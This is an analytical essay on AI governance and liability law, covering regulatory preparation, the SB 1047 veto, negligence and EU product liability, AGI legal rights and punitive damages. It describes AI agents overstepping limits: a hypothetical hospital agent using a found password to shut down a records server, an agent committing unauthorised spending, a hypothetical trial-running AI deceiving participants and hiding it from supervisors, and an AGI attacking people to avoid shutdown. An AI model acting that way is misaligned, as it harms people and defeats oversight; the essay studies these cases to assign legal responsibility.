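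The word "radical" refers to spending. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on useful preparation, since even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the expense. They are much less willing to hinder innovation, and they claim that their measures would hardly do so. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Audits would require more work, and they acknowledge that badly drafted reporting or whistleblower rules could do real damage.

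A government that has built the means to regulate may use them when it shouldn't. Winter and Bullock accept this danger and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them against its political opponents. These precautions are sensible, though they depend on the supervising officials behaving well.

### A worked example

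The argument for building capacity rests on option value, the value of being able to act later without committing to do so now. A small calculation shows how this works, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of the real risk.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country will need strong rules for AGI. If it does, having prepared raises the chance that the rules succeed by 50 percentage points, from 30% to 80%. Failure would cause 100 units of harm. The value of early preparation is then

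chance of need × gain from readiness × harm = 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5 units.

Testing teams and reporting channels that cost 1 unit are well worth having, but binding rules that cost 10 units in lost research and products are not worth imposing, even if they would achieve the same gain. The government is better off funding testing and reporting now and imposing the binding rules only if they become necessary.

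The answer changes with the inputs:

| Chance of need | Gain from readiness | Harm | Value of preparing | Capacity costing 1 | Binding rules costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 points | 100 | 5 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 1% | 50 points | 100 | 0.5 | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 30% | 50 points | 100 | 15 | Worth it | Worth it |
| 10% | 5 points | 100 | 0.5 | Not worth it | Not worth it |
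| 10% | 50 points | 1,000 | 50 | Worth it | Worth it |

The last column overstates the value of binding rules because it compares them with doing nothing. A government that can get most of the benefit for 1 unit should ask what the rules would add. In the bottom row, where the harm is 1,000 units, early rules that raise the chance of success from 80% to 85% would add 5 units of value at a cost of 10. They would be worth having if they raised it to 95%, which would add 15 units. People who favour strong rules now therefore need to believe both that the danger is great and that well-prepared rules would come too late or work much less well.

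The calculation can include the risk that regulators will misuse their new capacity. Suppose building this capacity creates a 20% chance that the government will impose the 10-unit rules needlessly. The expected loss is 2 units, which cuts the net gain from 4 units to 2. A 40% chance would reduce the net gain to zero.

All this may look more exact than it is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on forecasts of human extinction. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, describes public decisions about AI in which people cannot identify all the options or consequences, or even define the scope of the problem. In such cases, any formula would leave out the outcomes nobody has thought of.

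Still, some decisions don't need a precise number. With the other inputs as in the first row, capacity is worth its cost whenever the chance of need is above 2%, and binding rules only when it is above 20%. People whose estimates range from 3% to 19% can therefore agree to build capacity but not impose binding rules. In the first row, anything spent above 5 units is wasted, which is a reason not to spend almost without limit. Winter and Bullock's larger claim holds only if the harm or the benefit is much greater.

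### Lead time and warning time

The 50-point gain in the example depends on timing. Waiting for the evidence fails when an institution takes longer to build than the time between clear evidence of a danger and the harm itself. If an agency takes three years to build and the harm comes one year after the evidence, a government that waits will be ready two years too late. If the harm comes five years after the evidence, the government can wait and lose nothing, so early preparation has little value.

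There is good evidence that *L* is long. Bengio and colleagues observe that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Winter and Bullock add that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing take time, and note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. The technical standards meant to support Europe's AI Act have also fallen behind schedule. An emergency may speed up a vote, but a new agency would still need several years to gain experience.

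*W* is harder to estimate and probably varies with the type of danger. A government might watch job losses build up over years, but it might not learn of a new hacking ability until someone used it. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws, to the public without warning. The developer would then have had months of notice that nobody else had.

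Reporting rules can give a government earlier warning by requiring developers to share what they already know. Hiring and legal preparation shorten the time it needs to respond. A government with only good reports or only good staff could still respond too late. This is the best reason to combine Casper and colleagues' proposals with those of Winter and Bullock.

Institutions built early may be designed for the wrong risks. An agency set up to inspect giant training runs would be poorly equipped if the danger came from small models or from how people combined them. Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to correct applies to institutions too, which is another reason to begin with general capacities rather than detailed rules.

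### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that events will move so fast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their slow adoption by people and organisations. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and they think drastic measures to control it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

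If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about adoption, *W* is long for most economic effects and governments can learn as they go. The argument is weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Software companies became more resilient to computer worms by paying people to report flaws and improving their updates. Governments could prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

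They hold what they call extraordinary interventions to a higher standard. A measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Controls on AI models may also delay the spread of capabilities only briefly, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

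This is a serious argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a much weaker one against preparation, because resilience also takes time to build. Securing the computers of every hospital and school could easily take longer than the few months' notice that Kapoor and Narayanan expect. They blame the slow progress on a federal government that is bad at ordinary policymaking. They support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, as do Winter and Bullock, who expect far more from the technology.

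By late 2026 the two sides had moved closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that would study both the power of AI and the obstacles to its use. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. They argue that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes.

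They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to get early warning of it. They see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's speed-up was on well-specified tasks. We can't tell from either result how long the gap will last, and it could close faster than a legislature can respond. Bommasani, who in 2024 wanted strong evidence before strong commitments, is now helping to collect that evidence.

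### The veto of SB 1047

The dispute over evidence directly affected American law in 2024. SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit their plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee them.

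Opponents said the danger was hypothetical. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Wiener answered in an interview with KQED that people were already trying to do the things the bill addressed, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that AI could make them easier. His reply showed that the motive existed, but the marginal risk, or how much a model would help, was still in dispute.

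Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he supported safety protocols and enforceable penalties. But he wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He also objected that the bill focused on large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

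His complaint about size soon looked well founded. Winter and Bullock note that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They conclude that an agency should have been able to update the definition. Casper and colleagues defend cost thresholds for process rules, where a badly chosen threshold usually results in some unnecessary paperwork.

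Their distinction exposes a gap in Newsom's reasoning. Uncertainty was a fair objection to the heavier parts of SB 1047, but the duty to write and submit safety plans would have produced some of the evidence he wanted, and he lost that evidence by vetoing the whole bill. He instead asked experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

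The following year California enacted SB 53, a narrower law made up mostly of process rules. It requires frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks and protects some employees who report such risks. Winter and Bullock support it as a second-best measure, because state governments generally lack the staff and security to handle the more detailed reports that a federal agency could collect.

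## How liability rules assign the cost of AI harm

California's SB 53 sets out what frontier developers must do before anyone gets hurt. If someone gets hurt anyway, who bears the loss depends on which liability rule the court applies, and often on who is suing.

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A hospital pays a software company for an AI agent that maintains the hospital's computers. The company built the agent on a frontier developer's model. One evening a technician tells the agent to update the pharmacy's software and goes home. Another server keeps interrupting the update, so the agent searches the network, finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to shut that server down. The server held the patients' records, and the hospital needs three days to restore them. It turns away ambulances and loses $20 million. A nurse who can't see a patient's record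 gives the patient a drug that causes an allergic reaction and brain damage.

Nobody told the agent to interact with the server. The patient had no contract with the software company or the developer and had probably never heard of either.

### Negligence, from duty to damages

The patient could sue all three organisations. To win a negligence claim against the developer, she would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and what the injury cost her.

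Duty is the easiest element for her to establish. American law generally requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites this rule. A developer that sells a model for running other people's computers creates such a risk. The hospital would have more trouble, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases and expect businesses to allocate those losses by contract. The hospital's contract with the software company may cap what it can recover.

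A court deciding whether the developer breached its duty must judge which precautions were reasonable. The best-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if its burden, *B*, was less than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*. Economists now apply this test, known as the Hand formula, to each extra precaution, comparing its cost with the expected harm it would prevent.

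Suppose the developer could have spent $2 million making the agent stop and ask before it used a password that nobody had given it. That would have cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, across all the hospitals using the agent, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

(0.01 − 0.005) × $1 billion = $5 million,

so leaving out the precaution was negligent. Now suppose another $4 million of testing would cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.2%. It would prevent only $3 million of expected harm, and the developer could skip it without being negligent.

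Courts seldom do this arithmetic openly. A jury usually hears evidence about what a careful company would have done, which may include whether the developer followed a recognised technical standard. The inputs are also hard to estimate for AI, because a new model has no accident record. If the loss in the example were $300 million instead of $1 billion, the $2 million precaution would reduce the expected loss by only $1.5 million, so leaving it out would be reasonable.

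To prove causation, the patient has to show that she would more likely than not have escaped injury if the developer had taken care. The $2 million precaution would have halved the chance of an outage, so it would have prevented only about half of all outages, which doesn't meet that standard. On those figures alone, the developer was negligent under the Hand formula, but the patient still loses. She needs evidence about this particular outage, such as a log showing that the agent used the password at the point where the missing safeguard would have stopped it.

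She also has to show that her injury was a foreseeable result of the developer's carelessness. Matthias's responsibility gap could make this difficult, since nobody foresaw this particular server and password. But developers know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that such general foresight helps to establish a duty, but that does not settle how to divide the blame among the developer, the software company and the hospital that left a password in a file.

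If she established liability, the court would award damages for her medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. It could add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. However, she could collect only as much as the developer was able to pay.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the agent was defective. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. For design defects, many courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which means applying much of the Hand formula again. California also lets a jury find a defect if a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An agent that uses a stray password to shut down patients' records would probably fail that test.

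Under full strict liability, she would need to prove only that the agent caused her injury. American courts reserve this rule for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Suppose the developer takes the $2 million precaution and reasonably skips the $4 million one. That leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, or $5 million a year in expected harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that harm because the developer was careful. If selling the agent to hospitals earns the developer $4 million a year, it will keep selling, even though the expected harm exceeds its earnings. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the $5 million, so it might sell to fewer hospitals, keep the agent out of pharmacies or leave the market. Shavell argued in 1980 that courts can judge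 how carefully a company acted but rarely ask whether it should have done less of the activity.

Strict liability can also lead a developer to withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. In the same example, suppose people who never pay the developer gain another $3 million a year, perhaps because hospitals run more smoothly and everyone waits less. The agent then brings $7 million of benefits for $5 million of expected harm, but a strictly liable developer that earns only $4 million would still withdraw it. This objection, which Ramakrishnan raises, is strongest for cheap, widely useful models and weakest for activities whose gains go mainly to the company.

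Liability rules also affect how victims behave. A hospital that knew the developer would pay for every outage would have less reason to clear old passwords off its network. Strict liability rules therefore usually let a court reduce an award when the injured party was partly at fault.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law written with physical goods in mind. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date and kept the old law for products released before it, which would have left products released on the day itself under neither law, so a correction in May 2026 changed the wording.

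Software now counts as a product, even when a company supplies it free of charge in the course of business. Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, confirms that AI systems count as products. In the hospital case, the agent would be the product and the frontier developer's model a component of it.

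A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the other products it is likely to connect to, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A product does not become defective just because a better version is released.

The largest practical change is that a court can order a frontier developer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The developer holds the test results, design records and logs, while the patient has almost no evidence. The court can also order the developer to present the evidence in a form that she and the judge can understand. The disclosure request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

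The court must also presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. This could solve the 50% problem for her, because the developer would have to prove that the outage would have happened anyway. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, if she shows that it is likely. Companies may rebut any of these presumptions.

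She can sue the software company, and also the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Either may have to pay her the full amount and then recover a share from the other. If either is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative in Europe. If there is neither, she can sue a business that handles the product's distribution or, as a last resort, a seller that fails to identify any of the others within a month. A contract cannot take away these rights. A company also cannot reduce what it owes her because someone else contributed to the harm, so a developer whose defective model let a hacker in would still have to compensate her in full.

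Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The patient can therefore claim for the brain damage, but the hospital can't use the directive to recover its $20 million.

A developer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence matters a great deal for AI because a developer might argue that current methods aren't good enough to find every dangerous tendency in a large model. The patient could answer that the tendency of agents to exceed their permissions was well known. The relevant period includes the time the product stays under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its model has to keep up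 with research after release. Countries may also keep older laws that remove the defence, so the result of the patient's claim could depend on the country. Finland removes the defence and Germany mostly doesn't, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had to pass by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by the end of the summer, as Reed Smith reported, and Slovakia finished later. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). But many countries were late. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that in late November Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or unpassed bills.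 France took more than ten years to implement the 1985 directive, and Cleary Gottlieb expects long delays again. A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so in a country that is late she would depend on judges interpreting the old national law in light of the new directive.

### Why the AI Liability Directive was dropped

A hospital that wants to recover its own losses has to rely on its contract or on ordinary national law, which usually requires proving fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims (Council of the European Union, 2024). The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, saying that it foresaw no agreement.

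Opponents had argued that the new product rules made a second directive unnecessary. That is largely true for an injured patient, who already gets disclosure of evidence and presumptions under those rules, but not for a hospital, school or bank suing over its own losses, or for someone whose loss is purely financial. These claimants must rely on national law to obtain evidence, and some of the 27 national systems give them little access to a defendant's records.

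### American lawsuits and bills

Tort law in the United States is mainly state law, and it is unclear whether product liability covers AI models. The Minnesota law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have typically treated software as a service. A person injured by a service, rather than a product, usually has to prove negligence.

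The first important ruling came in a Florida case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The ruling decided only that the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it. It is therefore premature to call the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco moment", as one journalist did according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

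Most attention has since moved to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. A February 2026 order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped their suit with others in San Francisco. The National Law Review counted twelve cases at that stage. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

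In a separate suit, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a claim that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly designed for coming off her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). State attorneys general can sue without an injured person having to find a lawyer, and eight of them filed their own suits against OpenAI that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits with earlier claims against Meta.

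None of these cases closely resembles the hospital's. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's answers are a form of expression, and that a user's own decisions came between the answer and the harm. The Minnesota article predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and on the facts of each conversation. If an agent shuts down a server, the developer of the underlying model would find both arguments much harder to make. But it could blame the software company that built the agent and the hospital that deployed it, which OpenAI can't do when someone uses ChatGPT directly.

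Under California's AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer use its autonomy alone as a defence, as Yao notes. The developer in the hospital case could still deny that it was careless or that its model caused the injury.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A company that used someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Under the bill, the patient would not have to spend years arguing over whether an agent is a product or a service. She would still have to prove that the developer's design caused her injury, which would probably cost more to litigate.

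### When an agent acts without an order

AB 316 rules out one excuse but does not specify how to divide the blame. Yao proposes dividing it under the rules that courts already apply to people who work together, and illustrates the problem with an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, an expense he had not authorised.

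Yao would have a court read the agent's log and examine the step that caused the harm. The court would ask whether a person set a goal that a chain of steps connected to the harm, whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as an irreversible action or one affecting outsiders, without asking. In the hospital case, the technician set a goal, the shutdown was a means of reaching it, and the agent used the password without permission and without asking. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the job. The client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods, so the technician's instruction alone would not make the hospital liable.

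If the log showed no connection to the technician's goal, Yao would compare the agent to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving one's duties to do something unrelated. An employer isn't normally liable for harm an employee causes on a frolic. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, because it built an agent that could abandon its task without checking with anyone.

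From these comparisons Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers. An agent would have to

- describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it
- show how uncertain its advice is and where the advice comes from
- check at intervals that it is still pursuing the user's goal
- keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

If records are missing, a court could assume they would have counted against whoever controlled them. A judge can check whether these features exist without understanding how the model works. In the hospital case, meeting the standard would have delayed the pharmacy's update by only a few hours, while the agent waited from midnight until morning for an answer about the password.

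Comparisons with contractors and employees are of limited help because an AI agent has no money and no legal existence, so an injured person can't sue it. They can sue a human contractor who causes harm, or an employee who causes harm while acting for their own purposes outside the job. The rules for these cases may explain why the user of an AI agent shouldn't pay, but they don't explain why the developer should. To hold the developer liable, the injured person must argue separately that its design was careless or defective, under ordinary negligence and product law.

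The standard also depends heavily on logs and confirmation requests. A log reliably shows which commands an agent ran, but a model's written reasons may not be what produced its behaviour. Deciding whether it had "abandoned" its goal could therefore be guesswork. People who receive fifty confirmation requests a day soon approve them without reading. Yao anticipates part of this problem by arguing that a single permission at setup would not excuse everything an agent did later, although an informed choice to let it run unattended could shift some blame to the user.

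Mukherjee and Chang take a related approach to longer chains of agents. In their example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates others that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and each person involved can say that the machine chose the method. Mukherjee and Chang propose using the system's visible features as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would be evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences would be evidence of foresight, and its safety features would be evidence of care. The court would then trace responsibility back to developers, customisers and users. This avoids giving AI any legal status, which Idaho and Utah forbid by statute. But a model's ability to predict an outcome is weak evidence that its developer foresaw that outcome. A court that treated the model's ability as the developer's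 foresight could punish a company for building a more capable system.

### Rights and duties for AGI itself

All these proposals hold people responsible for what their machines do. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue that this won't be enough once AI systems can carry out long plans of their own and pursue goals that conflict with ours. They want the law to give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring some tort claims.

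The argument uses game theory. People would want to switch off an AGI whose goals conflicted with theirs, and the AGI could not achieve its goals if they did. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

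Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties can't deter an AGI from attacking people if it already expects them to shut it down, because it has nothing more to lose. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help either, since the AGI would have little reason to believe that people would honour it. Trade could help because both sides gain from it. People might provide computing power in exchange for a new medicine, and the prospect of many more such deals would make peace more valuable than attack. Property rights would let the AGI keep what it earned, and the right to bring tort claims would protect it from threats. Once it owned something, courts could also fine it, so the law could impose duties on it as well as grant it rights.

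Trade improves the odds of peace. If it raises the value of peace from 3 to 8 in the example, a side that expects peace does best by keeping it, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Each side therefore still has to trust the other, and people could confiscate an AGI's property as easily as they could break a promise not to switch it off.

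Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that these rights would help a hostile AGI gain power. They reply that people would remain worth trading with even if AI did every job better, because an AGI would save its time for its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that both sides can gain from trade. It doesn't imply that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AGI would gain more by trading with them than by taking their land and electricity. The argument works best for systems powerful enough to be dangerous but not powerful enough to win a conflict without heavy losses.

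Giving AI systems property could also weaken the protection that people like the patient have now. A company might run its riskiest work through an agent that owned only $10,000 and tell anyone injured to sue the agent. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the developer liable alongside the agent.

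## Liability for harms too large to compensate

Keeping a developer liable for its agents helps injured people only if the developer can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages a court might order. As Shavell noted, liability deters such a company less.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

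0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

If $100 million of extra testing would halve the risk, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would skip it. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the calculation already assumes that the developer pays whether or not it was careful.

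The developer also has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds $50 billion. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage under the first and $5 trillion under the second, but the second would earn more. A strictly liable developer with less than $1 trillion in assets would choose the second, since either disaster would ruin it.

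Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that took more care might persuade a jury that it had been reasonable and so keep its assets. But the developer gains from this only if the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids, and in his own example it doesn't. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, while a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% risk. The comprehensive programme would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm for an extra $190 million, so the Hand formula requires it. With the basic programme, though, the developer expects to lose only $50 million in court (1% of its $5 billion), so even complete immunity wouldn't be worth the extra $190 million to it.

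The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a developer more reckless. After a ruinous accident, a court may take years to order the developer to pay. Ramakrishnan warns that the developer might use that time to "gamble for resurrection" by racing to build a more powerful model that could earn enough to save it. The developer would have little left to lose if this caused a second disaster.

Some disasters would also stop the courts from working, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Even when the courts still work, judges sometimes limit damages for very large accidents because they consider enormous liability unfair, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

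### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks when their systems cause smaller accidents. He would start by making developers strictly liable. Nobody knows how to make very powerful models reliably safe, so he expects that injured people often could not name a reasonable precaution that would have protected them. Like Shavell, he also thinks courts rarely question the activity itself, here the decision to release the model at all.

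Ramakrishnan replies that courts can ask this. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. If Ramakrishnan is right, Weil needs strict liability less than he supposes, but the rest of his proposal could still work under negligence.

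Punitive damages could hold AI deployers liable for the risk of harms too large to compensate. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The system's deployers presumably thought it was safe, and they couldn't have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. Suppose a jury finds that deploying it also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

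Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- *N* is the expected harm, from the same conduct, that would be too large to compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the conduct.
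- *EP* measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk.
- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the compensable injuries.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion, *CP* is $100,000 and *CT* is $10 million. If precautions against each participant's injury would reduce the catastrophic risk equally, the last fraction is 1 and the formula gives $20 million.

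This example leaves out the chance that no smaller accident will happen. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is $100 million in expectation. If a compensable accident happens only 10% of the time, the developer will escape payment the other 90%. Each such accident must therefore carry

$100 million / 0.10 = $1 billion

in punitive damages. The formula gives the same answer if *CT* is the harm that people should have expected beforehand. An accident that does $10 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening has an expected harm of $1 million, so its victims together would receive ten times *N*.

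Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but also suggests that a court could measure the harm the system actually did. The court would then divide by $10 million rather than $1 million, and the developer would expect to pay only a tenth of what it should. The $2 billion award in the clinical trial is therefore large enough only if an accident of that kind was certain to happen.

### The same precautions must reduce both risks

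The fraction *EP* / *EA* makes damages larger for accidents where reducing the harm to the plaintiff would also do more to reduce catastrophic risk. If halving the expected harm to a plaintiff would also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If it would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.

Suppose half of the $10 million of harm in the trial came from deception and half from an error in calculating doses. Preventing the deception might require better methods for detecting dishonest AI, which would also help against a system that was planning something worse. Correcting the dose calculation would help much less. If these benefits are given values of 1 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. The deceived participants would receive about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and those who got the wrong dose about $333 million. The developer would still pay $2 billion in total, but it would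 have more reason to work on preventing deception.

A developer might still train its model to avoid small, visible frauds without making it any less likely to cause a catastrophe. Weil's formula is meant to remove the incentive to do this. If the training reduced the probability of a small accident from 10% to 1%, the punitive damages for each accident would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the developer would still expect to pay $100 million. But if it reduced the probability to 0.1%, the damages would have to be $100 billion, which our $50 billion developer couldn't pay. If it eliminated small accidents altogether, the developer would pay nothing, an exception that Weil acknowledges. A developer could therefore still lower its expected liability by suppressing enough small accidents. A court would also have to work out whether accidents were rare because the model was safe or because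 the developer had suppressed only the small ones.

### Whether there will be enough warnings

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives a rule of thumb for how large a catastrophe punitive damages can cover. If smaller accidents are 1,000 times as common as the catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss.

The rule follows from the calculation above. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *H* its harm, *q* the probability of a smaller accident, and *W* the most that the developer and its insurer can pay. The award must be *pH* / *q*, and it can't exceed *W*, so the largest harm the system can cover is

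*H* = *W* × (*q* / *p*).

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Weil said that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. If there were a thousand warning incidents for every catastrophe, policies of that size could cover $10 trillion in total, but with only ten incidents they could cover $100 billion.

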